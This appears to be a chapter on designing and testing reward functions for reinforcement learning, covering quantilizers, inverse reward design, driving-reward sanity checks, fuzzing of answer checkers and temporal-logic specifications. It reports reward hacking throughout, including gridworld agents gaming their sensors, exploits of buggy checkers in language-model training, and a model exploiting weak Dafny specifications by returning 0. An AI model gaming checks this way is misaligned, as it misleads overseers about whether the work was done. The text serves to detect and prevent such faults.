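In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which limits how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. The designer supplies a base distribution P, which gives the probability of each plan under ordinary behaviour, such as that of people doing the same task. The agent ranks the plans by score and picks one at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to their probabilities under P.

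Every plan in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other plan gets probability zero. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an exact formula that also covers ties at the cut-off, where the plans share whatever probability is left. In all cases, the new probability Q(x) of a plan x is at most P(x)/q. If h(x) is the harm that plan x does, and harm is never negative, then

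expected harm = Σ Q(x)h(x) ≤ Σ P(x)h(x)/q = (ordinary expected harm)/q

For example, if ordinary driving leads to a crash in one trip in 100,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 crashes in at most one trip in 1,000. The proof does not use the score, so the bound holds even for harms the designer never considered.

In the two-good problem, suppose ordinary behaviour picks x = 20 once in 10,000 times and otherwise picks a whole number from 0 to 10 with equal probability. A maximiser always picks 20. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks it once in 1,000 times, so its expected loss from that choice is about 1.02. This is ten times the figure for ordinary behaviour, as the bound allows.

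| Agent | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | 1.53 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Maximiser | −1,022 |

The quantilizer almost always avoids the disaster, but it is still worse than ordinary behaviour. It makes the rare disaster more likely than ordinary behaviour does, and it usually picks x = 10, which scores well but is worth less to the owner than an even split.

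The bound offers little protection when ordinary behaviour carries even a small risk of something terrible. With q = 0.00001, the driving example would allow a crash on every trip. The bound also weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each decision separately. After six decisions with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence can be a million times as likely as under ordinary behaviour. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

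*Embedded Agency* compares the method to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and asks where a trustworthy heap would come from. Records of ordinary behaviour mostly describe ordinary conditions, so they may contain nothing useful for a robot whose battery is almost empty or one that has reached the edge of its simulator. The designer also has to decide how selective the agent should be. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies quantilizing agents whose observed rewards might be wrong, sets this threshold by hand and leaves open how an agent could adjust it as it learns.

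Limiting an agent in this way also reduces its performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, predicts that weaker optimisation will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it restricts the agent's planning everywhere, not only where the goal function is wrong. The report is more positive about limiting how far ahead an agent is trained to optimise. It cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which short-sighted training, combined with approval of each step, prevented language-model agents from learning multi-step hacks.

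### Inverse reward design

The designs so far limit how hard an agent pursues its score. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead changes how the agent interprets the score. The agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, given the environment the designer had in mind.

The method assumes that a designer is likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour in the training environment. In symbols,

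P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the expected true return, in training, of the behaviour that the written reward produces, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of evidence under each hypothesis into the probability of each hypothesis given the evidence, then yields a probability for every candidate true reward.

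Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a gridworld called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and writes a reward for training maps that are 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also contain 5% lava, which the designer forgot about. Rewards that penalise lava and rewards that favour it produce the same behaviour on maps without lava, so the written reward does not indicate which is right.

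The robot in the experiment plans for the worst candidate. If a lava cell is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10, the worst candidate counts it as −10, so the robot takes a detour. A robot that maximised the average over the candidates would value the cell at zero and drive through lava whenever it was a short cut.

In the simplest version, the robot had a sensor reading for each type of terrain, and it reliably avoided the lava. In another version, the readings from two sensors matched during training but differed on lava, which one sensor registered as grass and the other as the target. A robot that took the reward literally could drive to the lava, while the cautious robot went to the real target, where both readings matched.

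A harder version replaced the terrain labels with 50 raw measurements per cell. The cautious robot still did well when the designer's reward was a weighted sum of these measurements. It had more trouble when a program first classified each cell as dirt, grass or target and the reward depended on those labels. The labels are not a weighted sum of the measurements, so the robot had to both find a weighted sum that matched the behaviour in training and work out how uncertain it was.

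Planning for the worst case requires a reference point. Suppose action A is worth 3 under one candidate reward and 1 under another, while action B is worth 0 and 2. The worst cases are 1 and 0, so the robot chooses A. If the designer measures everything relative to B, A is worth 3 and −1, and B is worth 0 under both, so the robot chooses B. A robot that maximises the average would choose A either way.

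Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. If the starting state always counts as zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Comparing with typical behaviour in training worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

The robot is cautious about anything unfamiliar, so it would avoid even an unexpected pot of gold. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would describe what the designer wants.

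Asking the designer can resolve some of this uncertainty. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys flights. Its user would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks a $7 non-stop flight over a $6 flight with a stop, but forgets about overnight flights because the program never wrongly chose one. Later it buys a cheap overnight flight. Ordinary inverse reward design cannot determine whether she would mind, because it infers from her reward only that the $7 flight was the best one available.

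The program asks the user to choose between two reward functions, one of which would pick a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the best flight on offer, but her answer shows how much she dislikes flying overnight. In tests with simulated users, asking about small sets of reward functions led to better choices in new environments than the original method did, sometimes after only five questions. This was true even when the program picked the sets at random, and choosing the most informative questions improved the results further.

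These questions all concern the training environment, so they cannot reveal preferences about anything that appears only later. *Risk Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* extends the method by updating the probabilities as batches of test data arrive. The agent then plans cautiously under the remaining uncertainty.

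## Testing a goal function

Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward may be wrong and makes the agent cautious about it. A designer can also look for mistakes directly, most easily by writing down a few possible episodes, good and bad, and working out their scores before training the agent.

In the corridor, this takes one line of arithmetic per starting cell. From cell s, walking to the goal returns 10 − c(10 − s) and walking to the pit returns −1 − cs, so the goal is better only if c(10 − 2s) is less than 11. With c = 1.5, this is true at cell 2 but false at cell 1, where the goal returns −3.5 and the pit returns −2.5. An agent at cell 2 should head for the goal, but if it moves one cell to the left while exploring, its best move is to continue into the pit.

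### Eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks of this kind and applied them to 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They studied ten of the papers in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step, so they relied largely on correspondence with the authors.

| Fault to look for | Example from driving |
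|---|---|
| Shaping without a guarantee | A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian |
| Wrong order of preference | A crash scores higher than staying parked |
| Wrong tolerance of risk | Driving scores higher than staying parked even if crashes are frequent |
| Loopholes | The car circles to collect a progress reward again and again |
| Missing attributes | The reward ignores passengers' comfort |
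| Redundant attributes | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both count damage to the car |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the weights until one learning program drives well |
| Incomplete description | A paper leaves out the discount factor or the conditions that end an episode |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

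Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping, and arguably two more did. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 in detail. None of the eight described its shaping rewards separately from the true reward or discussed whether the bonuses left the best policy unchanged, as potential-based bonuses would. One racing paper did report that its cars missed the best line through the bends because the reward kept pulling them towards the centre of the track.

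To check for a loophole, the designer takes an episode with odd behaviour, edits that behaviour out and scores both versions. If the edited version scores lower, the goal function rewards the behaviour. In the corridor with a one-sided bonus, for instance, removing one step back and one step forward lowers the return by 0.5.

### A crash or a parked car

Knox and colleagues compared two drives to test whether reward functions rank outcomes the way people do. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other, it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would choose the parked car. Nine of the ten reward functions could be scored on both drives, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return.

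A goal function can easily score a crash higher than staying parked. Suppose a trip is 10 kilometres long, the car earns 1 point per kilometre, and a crash loses 3 points. Crashing halfway returns 5 − 3 = 2, while staying parked returns 0. The designer has to compare the penalty with the reward for the whole distance before the crash, not with the reward for a single kilometre.

Raising the penalty to 20 points fixes the order, since the crash now returns −15. But it leaves open how often the car may crash before driving becomes worse than staying parked. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds. Driving and parking score equally when

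G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

In the example, this is 0 = 10p − 15(1 − p), so p = 0.6. The car then completes 1.5 trips for every trip that ends in a crash, and each crash trip adds half a trip's distance:

kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of trip = (1.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 20

A car that crashes every 21 kilometres would therefore score better than one that stays parked. With 1 point per kilometre and no other terms, the break-even distance between crashes, in kilometres, equals the crash penalty in points. A designer who accepts one crash per million kilometres needs a penalty of a million points.

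Knox and colleagues worked out this distance for the same nine rewards. For comparison, they estimated how far American drivers aged 16 and 17 would travel between crashes when legally drunk, using a study that put the risk at 37 times normal. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers would score higher by driving than by parking. Real-world safety standards apply to all of the rewards except one, which came from a paper about a racing video game.

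A huge crash penalty could stop the car from learning. A beginner crashes constantly, so it would learn, correctly, that staying parked scores better than driving, and it would get no practice. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or using a small crash penalty at first and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The learning program must also preserve the size of the penalty. If it clips every reward to between −1 and 1, as DQN did on Atari games, the penalty for a crash is no larger than the reward for a kilometre of progress.

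Later driving rewards have similar problems. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a car stuck behind an obstacle may score higher by hitting it. If the car loses 0.1 points for each step it waits and 10 for a crash, crashing scores higher whenever the wait would last more than 100 steps. Many of the rewards they reviewed penalised every collision equally, whether the car had touched a kerb slowly or hit a pedestrian at speed. Others gave points for speed or distance even if the car was driving away from its destination. Nine of the publications left out comfort.

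One of the better formulas in the review by Abouelazm and his co-authors sets the crash reward to −x(v² + 0.5), where v is the car's speed and x is a weight. Without the 0.5, a collision would carry no penalty at the boundary where v = 0, when the car is standing still. The field lacked a standard framework for validating rewards, and they call for one.

### Gridworlds with a hidden score

Scoring episodes by hand exposes a bad episode only if someone thinks of it first. A trained agent may produce one that nobody imagined, but someone still has to recognise it as bad. The gridworlds of Leike and colleagues automate that recognition with a performance function hidden from the agent.

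In one simulated boat race, the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, and the performance function counts how far it travels around the track. Stepping back and forth on one arrow tile earns as much reward as sailing around the track, which is the intended behaviour. In another simulation, the agent waters tomatoes, each of which has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward counts the tomatoes that look watered to the agent. If the agent walks onto a tile with a bucket, the bucket covers its head and every tomato looks watered.

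Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. They used 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, so the results describe agents that had mostly learned to earn the reward. With both algorithms, the agents moved back and forth on the arrow tile and stood in the bucket, which earned them high rewards but low performance scores.

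In one of the worlds where the visible and hidden scores are identical, agents learn to cross a bridge over lava and are then tested on a map where the bridge is shifted by one cell. Their average returns on the test map were −78.5 and −72.5, although reaching the goal is worth 50 points. Some ran straight into the lava, while others bumped into the same wall until the episode ended. The goal function was sound, but the agents had learned a route that worked on only one map.

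A hidden score can be useful for a new task even if it is imperfect or would make a poor reward. It does not have to be easy to learn from, so it can be a yes or no at the end of an episode, use information that the agent never receives, or take minutes to compute. It helps most when its errors differ from those of the reward, as with the distance around the track and the arrow tiles. Leike and colleagues caution that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that none exists.

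### Small tests for early endings

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) presents even simpler tasks, each of which tests for one fault. In two of them, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step gives a reward of 1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode at once.

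Both tasks are necessary because a program with a built-in bias will pass one of them. Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of the same adversarial imitation method. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. A benchmark with only survival tasks would have given the first two high scores because of a bias that was present before training.

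The suite is for algorithms that learn from demonstrations or human judgements, but the same pair of tasks can check a training program that uses hand-written rewards. The corridor with c = 1 and a five-step training limit would also test how the program handles truncation, if some episodes start near the goal. A program that treats the time limit as a real ending will send the agent from cell 2 into the pit.

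Tests this small run quickly and help locate specific faults. They provide little evidence of whether the goal function for the real task is right, so they belong before the larger tests.

### Optimisers and fuzzers

An optimiser selects only for score, so it is well suited to finding ways to score highly that nobody intended. A designer can therefore test a new goal function by running a short, throwaway search against it and watching the highest-scoring episodes. If success comes too easily, as it did with Feldt's aircraft controllers, the search may have found an unintended solution.

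Software testers do something similar with fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to the programs that check language models' answers during reinforcement learning. For each kind of task, Ray wrote two checkers, one with deliberate but realistic bugs and a stricter version, and gave both the same generated answers. Any answer that the buggy checker accepted and the strict one rejected was a likely exploit.

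The buggy checkers accepted 83% of the wrong answers to arithmetic problems, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict checkers accepted none. An arithmetic checker that took the first number anywhere in the text accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Adding a rule that required a marked final answer cut this to 28. Then adding a check for contradictory answers rejected no more, and adding a tighter numerical tolerance rejected the remaining 28.

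Exploits were also easy to find without seeing the checker's code. Drawing answers from a fixed pool and observing only the reward, Ray found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 trials for arithmetic and 98 of 100 for tool calls, and within four tries in every trial. Since Ray planted the bugs and designed the pool, these figures show how quickly a search can find such bugs but not how common they are in real checkers.

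Ray also tested existing software. One widely available checker, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right number without giving it as the final answer. Whether this is a bug depends on what the user wants to reward. A second program, jsonschema, could not read any of the 80 wrong tool calls it was given, so the fact that it accepted none of them doesn't show how well it judges input it can read. A test report should count unreadable inputs separately from rejected ones so that readers don't mistake a test like this for a successful one.

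In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied bugs that nobody had planted. MBPP, a popular set of short programming exercises, has about three tests per exercise, and an extended version has about 105. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each exercise from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted which exercises would reward faulty code during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Close inspection of 2,821 wrongly rewarded solutions found real bugs in about 48%, while the others mostly reflected problems with the tests.

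The damage was still small. After 400 training steps, models trained with the original tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on new exercises than models trained with the extra ones. The share of wrongly rewarded solutions did not grow, and the untrained models already made the same errors. However, the models were small and the training runs were short. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), which studies rewards for coding agents, concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as the model improves. A designer should therefore repeat the search whenever the agent becomes much more capable.

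### Why test conditions have to vary

Fixed tests give an optimiser another pattern to exploit, as when Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to recognise his test inputs. Even random inputs did not reliably catch organisms that sped up their copying only some of the time.

An organism that shows the unwanted behaviour with probability q in each test passes n independent tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.5, ten tests would catch the behaviour 99.9% of the time. With q = 0.01, the organism would pass all ten about 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs in fewer than one episode in 1,000, a designer needs about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

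Boundary conditions are usually rare, so starting episodes at the boundary tests them much faster than repeating ordinary episodes. If a robot's battery nearly runs out once in 1,000 episodes, then 3,000 ordinary episodes contain about three examples, while 100 episodes that start with an almost empty battery contain 100. The designer still needs some ordinary episodes, because the agent may reach the boundary in a different state from the one the test sets up. Monitoring the agent in its normal environment, as Ofria finally did, also means there is no separate test for it to recognise.

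### Rewards that fit one algorithm

A reward can also look good only because of the learning algorithm it was tested with. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested this in Hungry Thirsty, a gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry.

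A reward function in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues let each number take one of nine values between −1 and 1. They discarded combinations that obviously favoured drinking forever, leaving 5,196 reward functions. For each, they trained ten agents with Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm, and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again. In a smaller experiment, they compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions written by people. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

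| What changed | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| γ from 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ from 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ from 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| The other five pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

One function gave 0.1 points when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further training runs, its agents averaged a total true score of roughly 87,000 to 102,000 with a discount factor (γ) of 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 with γ = 0.99. Reversals this large are clearly real, but the overall correlations are harder to interpret because averages over ten agents are noisy, and noise alone lowers a rank correlation. Many of the 5,196 functions may also misdescribe the task, in which case changing the discount factor can change which policy is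 best.

### How experts write rewards

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. The right policy earned the most reward under 83% of the final reward functions when food and water were close together, but under only 47% when they were as far apart as possible.

One participant gave −0.05 points for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for having only one of these problems, and 1 for having neither. Suppose for simplicity that thirst returns exactly ten steps after each drink. An agent that stays at the water is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.5 per step. If the food is 3 steps away, a round trip consists of 3 steps to the food, 7 steps of eating and 3 thirsty steps back:

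(3 × 0.5 + 7 × 1 − 3 × 0.05)/13 ≈ 0.64 per step

Going to eat is better. If the food is 9 steps away, the agent has time for only one step of eating:

(9 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 − 9 × 0.05)/19 ≈ 0.27 per step

Now the agent should stay at the water and never eat. The reward works at the short distance but fails at the long one. Booth and colleagues found the same when they computed the best policies exactly.

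The participants' remarks help explain such mistakes. Most (83%) ranked the four situations from best to worst and gave them numbers to match that order. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Almost all (97%) added shaping rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their reward. They counted a reward as overfitted if the participant had earlier tried one that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. For example, one participant dropped a reward whose agents reached a total of about 138,000 with the algorithm DDQN, and submitted one whose agents reached about 1,000. This definition is strict because it ignores the algorithm the participant had chosen. The rewards often did not carry over to other algorithms, but the submitted reward may still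 have been the best one for the participant's own program.

### The case for and against trial and error

Designers normally adjust a reward until the agent behaves well. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 experts had designed their latest reward this way. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had also done so.

Trial and error has advantages. Watching agents is often the only way to discover a loophole, as Karl Sims did with his falling creatures. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and suggest that trial and error had already removed any. Designers can also learn what they want this way, since people may not know that they dislike a jerky ride until they see one.

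A designer tuning a reward stops as soon as the behaviour looks right, having tested the reward with only one algorithm, one length of training and a few conditions. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final agent for longer than any of the trial agents, which may be long enough for it to find a loophole that the trials missed. Tuning the reward also distorts comparisons between algorithms, because the one used for tuning has an advantage over any other tested on the same reward.

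Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward. The first states the task and serves as the test, and the designer changes it only after learning something new about the task. The second is meant to help the agent learn, and the designer can tune it freely. This keeps most of the benefits of trial and error, but someone must be able to score the task. A designer can also save every episode in which the agent behaved oddly and rescore them all after each change, as programmers rerun tests for old bugs, because a later change may reopen a loophole unnoticed.

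### Reward code written by language models

Since 2023, language models have taken over much of this trial and error. In Eureka, the best-known early system, GPT-4 reads the simulator's code and writes several reward functions. Eureka trains an agent with each one, keeps the best, and gives GPT-4 statistics on how each part of the reward changed during training to use in writing the next batch. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of agents for physical tasks, reports that each round has 16 candidates. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) reports that Eureka's rewards matched those of human experts in 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

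Eureka needs a separate fitness score to choose the best candidate, and the original experiments used fitness functions that came with the benchmarks. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls the system's inability to define good performance for itself a serious limitation. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), a version of Eureka adapted to use GPT-6 Astra builds its own evaluator before it designs any rewards. This makes the method usable on new tasks, but a misunderstanding of the task could affect both the reward and the test.

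Most systems test the generated code in stages, first running it on dummy inputs to catch crashes. This does not catch code that runs but has the wrong meaning, such as a reward that mixes up the numbers of two actions. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* found this mistake repeatedly. One system, CARD, then checks whether a new reward ranks recorded successes above recorded failures, which automates the preference check of Knox and colleagues. This check takes almost no compute, but it covers only situations that earlier agents have reached.

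The next test is usually a short training run. In one task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A generated reward gave it 0.02 points for every step forward, and it walked in circles, solving the task only about 5% of the time. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* uses an automatic check for this pattern, which warns the language model writing the reward if the average return is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. With this feedback, success on the task averaged 97.6%, compared with 58.3% for rewards written in a single attempt. Much of the gain probably came from a list of common failures in the prompt, since the list alone produced 87.6%. The check can raise false alarms. On another task, success rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers removed it, though they did only three runs with the check and three without.

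Short runs can also mislead because an unskilled agent may never reach the states in which two rewards differ. In *RHyVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) copied a partly trained agent, trained each copy briefly with a different reward and compared the copies on the true task. The rankings were unstable early in training and became informative only once the agent had some skill. On a difficult robot-arm task, starting with a reward for partial progress and later switching to one closer to the real task gave a final success score of 0.163, compared with 0.022 for using the second reward throughout. The results varied widely between runs, and when a language model wrote the rewards, the best schedule depended on the set of candidate rewards.

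Training statistics also do not show how the agent achieved its score. *RDA* (2026) describes a robot that was supposed to deliver a package by pushing it. With Eureka's reward, the robot learned to throw the package instead, and the statistics did not reveal this. In RDA, a model that interprets images watches the trained agent and suggests changes. In a test on simulated humanoids, another language model scored how well the behaviour matched the instructions, giving RDA 0.70 and a version of Eureka 0.47.

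*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such systems under equal conditions and found that few of their many refinements clearly helped. It also questions the benchmark scores these systems rely on. On two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, nine of 67 trained policies reached at least 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, but human raters found all nine unnatural. Two simple hand-written policies, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, earned comparable rewards, so the fault lay in the reference reward rather than the learning.

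In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. A video may not show this. When raters judged whether a policy had completed its task, they agreed well with the benchmark on simple manipulation (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly on the care tasks (0.36) and the humanoid tasks (0.26). There were only two raters, and both had helped write the study. Still, a human or machine judge that sees only images cannot be expected to notice excessive force, so the test has to measure the force directly.

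### Tests for each kind of boundary

A designer can run most of the following tests with scripted episodes, before any training.

| Boundary | Test | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the episode | Score an agent that does nothing, from many starting states | It scores well without acting |
| Termination | From every starting state, compare the quickest bad ending with finishing the task | The bad ending scores higher |
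| Truncation | Cut a good episode short and inspect the learning target at the cut | The program drops the value of the next state |
| Repetition | Repeat a rewarded step together with the step that undoes it | The loop adds to the return |
| Zero or empty | Submit an empty output, a missing file and zero effort | The score is high or undefined |
| Maximum | Submit the largest values the program can store, and not-a-number values | The score improves, or the program accepts the input |
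| Unscored quantities | Set each one to its worst possible value | The score stays the same |
| Edge of the simulator | Replay the best episodes with shorter time steps | The score drops sharply |

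## Formal specifications and proofs

Replaying episodes, however many, cannot rule out a fault in one that nobody ran. If the simulation is small enough, a program can check every possible run and prove that none breaks a stated requirement. Someone must first write the requirement precisely enough for the program to read, and precise requirements also have boundary conditions.

### Two requirements in temporal logic

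A designer might want two things from the corridor agent: that it always avoids the pit and that it eventually reaches the goal. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, writes these requirements as

G ¬pit
F goal

G ("globally") means at every step, F ("finally") means at some step, and ¬ means "not". The label "pit" is true in cell 0, and "goal" is true in cell 10. Two other operators are common. X p means that p is true at the next step, and p U q means that q eventually becomes true and p stays true until then. The formula ¬pit U goal therefore allows the agent to fall into the pit after reaching the goal, while G ¬pit does not.

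A run either satisfies an LTL formula or violates it, but LTL describes infinite runs, and a program observes only the beginning of one. A single step into the pit proves that a run violates G ¬pit ("always avoid the pit"), but no number of safe steps proves that the run satisfies it. Reaching the goal proves that a run satisfies F goal ("eventually reach the goal"), but no number of steps short of the goal proves a violation. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) therefore uses four verdicts: true, false, currently true and currently false. After five safe steps that have not reached the goal, G ¬pit is currently true and F goal is currently false.

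A program that must reduce these verdicts to success or failure can go wrong at a time limit, as can one that confuses truncation with termination. Counting "currently false" as failure penalises an agent that is merely slow. Donnelly and his co-authors count "currently true" as success and end the run there. This suits tasks with a final step, but an agent told only to avoid the pit would be counted as successful after one safe step.

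### A reward automaton for the corridor

A reward automaton is a finite-state machine that reads events and gives rewards according to its current state. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines it by four parts: a set of states, a starting state, a rule for changing state and a rule for giving rewards. Suppose a run in the corridor now continues after the agent reaches either end, so the agent could leave the goal and later fall into the pit. Three automaton states are enough to track whether the agent has reached the goal and whether it has avoided the pit.

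| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| travelling | goal | arrived | 1 |
| travelling | pit | failed | 0 |
| arrived | pit | failed | −1 |
| any | anything else | unchanged | 0 |

The undiscounted return is 1 if the agent has reached the goal and never entered the pit, and 0 otherwise. Stepping in and out of the goal adds nothing to the return, because the automaton gives the point only when its state changes from "travelling" to "arrived". Discounting reduces the penalty for entering the pit later. At γ = 0.99, an agent that falls into the pit 100 steps after reaching the goal keeps about 0.63 points.

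The agent has to observe the automaton's state as well as its own cell. Otherwise, entering the goal would give a reward of sometimes 1 and sometimes 0, for no reason the agent could observe. In experiments by Donnelly and colleagues, agents that could see this state learned history-dependent tasks more effectively than agents that could not.

With 11 cells and three automaton states, the learning program must handle 33 combined states. Longer formulas can be much harder to handle. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, note that the computation needed to translate a formula can grow double-exponentially with the number of labels. A finite automaton also cannot count without limit, so it could check that a robot delivers exactly as many parcels as it collects only if the designer fixed a maximum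 number of parcels. That maximum would be another boundary to test.

Donnelly and his co-authors avoid this problem by letting the automaton store variables. Brozovich and his co-authors train a network to predict whether a run will satisfy the specification, and give the agent the network's internal features in place of an automaton's state, so they don't have to build an automaton. Their proof that this loses nothing assumes that any two automaton states give clearly different chances of success, which may not hold for every task.

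### Checking a driving reward before training

In *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Gu (2024) used a model checker to examine a reward automaton before training an agent with it. A model checker explores every reachable state of a model and either confirms that a property holds or returns a counterexample, which is a run that violates the property. The agent had to drive a simulated car into an intersection, turn left and reach a goal area without hitting anything.

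The early queries concerned the model, not the reward. They checked whether the rounded sensor readings could differ too much from the true values, whether any safe path existed, and whether any safe path reached the goal. Without a safe path to the goal, training would be a waste of time. The two path queries took under three seconds in total.

The reward automaton kept separate scores for safety, progress and comfort, in that order of priority. In normal driving, all three rose at the same rate. When the car came too close to an obstacle, the automaton entered an "unsafe" state in which the safety score fell and the other two did not change. Gu then checked whether the automaton always entered the right state, and whether the weighted total of the three scores was always zero or less in the unsafe state.

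A simple run breaks the last requirement. If the car drives normally for 10 time units, each score reaches 10, so with equal weights the total is 30 when the car first gets too close. Gu reports finding mistakes of this kind, in which the accumulated reward for progress exceeded the penalty for unsafe driving. The checks took less than 20 seconds and helped Gu choose the weights for an ordinary reward function:

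reward = 10 × safe + (5 + 100 × goal) × progress + comfort

Each named quantity is either 0 or 1. Outside the goal area, every safe step scores higher than every unsafe one, since a safe step without progress or comfort scores 10 and an unsafe step with both scores 6. But an unsafe step in the goal area scores 106, while a safe step elsewhere scores at most 16. None of the example queries covers this case.

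The automaton's collision rule has a similar weakness. It divides the safety score by a large number such as 100, so a collision cuts a score of 50 to 0.5, leaves a score of zero unchanged, and raises a score of −50 to −0.5. Subtracting a fixed amount would penalize a collision at any score. Gu points out that the rule is unnecessary if a safety shield, a filter that allows only provably safe actions, already prevents collisions.

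The proofs also leave out a lot. Gu tested one traffic scene, with obstacles on fixed paths. The exhaustive search cannot handle continuous positions and speeds, so it rounds them to whole numbers. When Gu deliberately made the rounding or the sensing too coarse, cars with a proven shield still came within the unsafe distance of an obstacle in simulation. With finer settings, this happened in none of 100 simulations, though that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

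Without a shield, training took 20 episodes with the automaton and 500 with the reward function, but with a shield it took 20 with either. The faulty weights that Gu's method exposed are stronger evidence for it, because this is only one comparison on one scene.

### Specifications that are true too easily

A requirement of the form "if A, then B" holds whenever A never happens. Suppose the designer requires the corridor agent to enter the goal immediately after reaching cell 9. An agent that paces between cells 2 and 3 forever satisfies this requirement vacuously, just as the empty list passed a sorting test. The designer can catch this by also using the model checker to look for a run under the same policy that reaches cell 9.

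In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a language model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks each program against a formal specification. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum, but the model also exploited weak specifications. One required only that the result be zero or more, and the model earned full reward by always returning 0. Another contained a function that computed the right answer, and the model just called it.

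Tan found these cases among five logged problems, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts. After a language model rated the specifications of 2,334 problems from a wider collection, Tan kept 1,149 and trained again. This time the reward peaked at 24.7% and fell to 9.7% by the end. A larger model later solved 31.1% with up to four attempts and the verifier's error messages to guide it. In the original experiment, the verifier was right to accept programs that always returned 0, because they met the specification.

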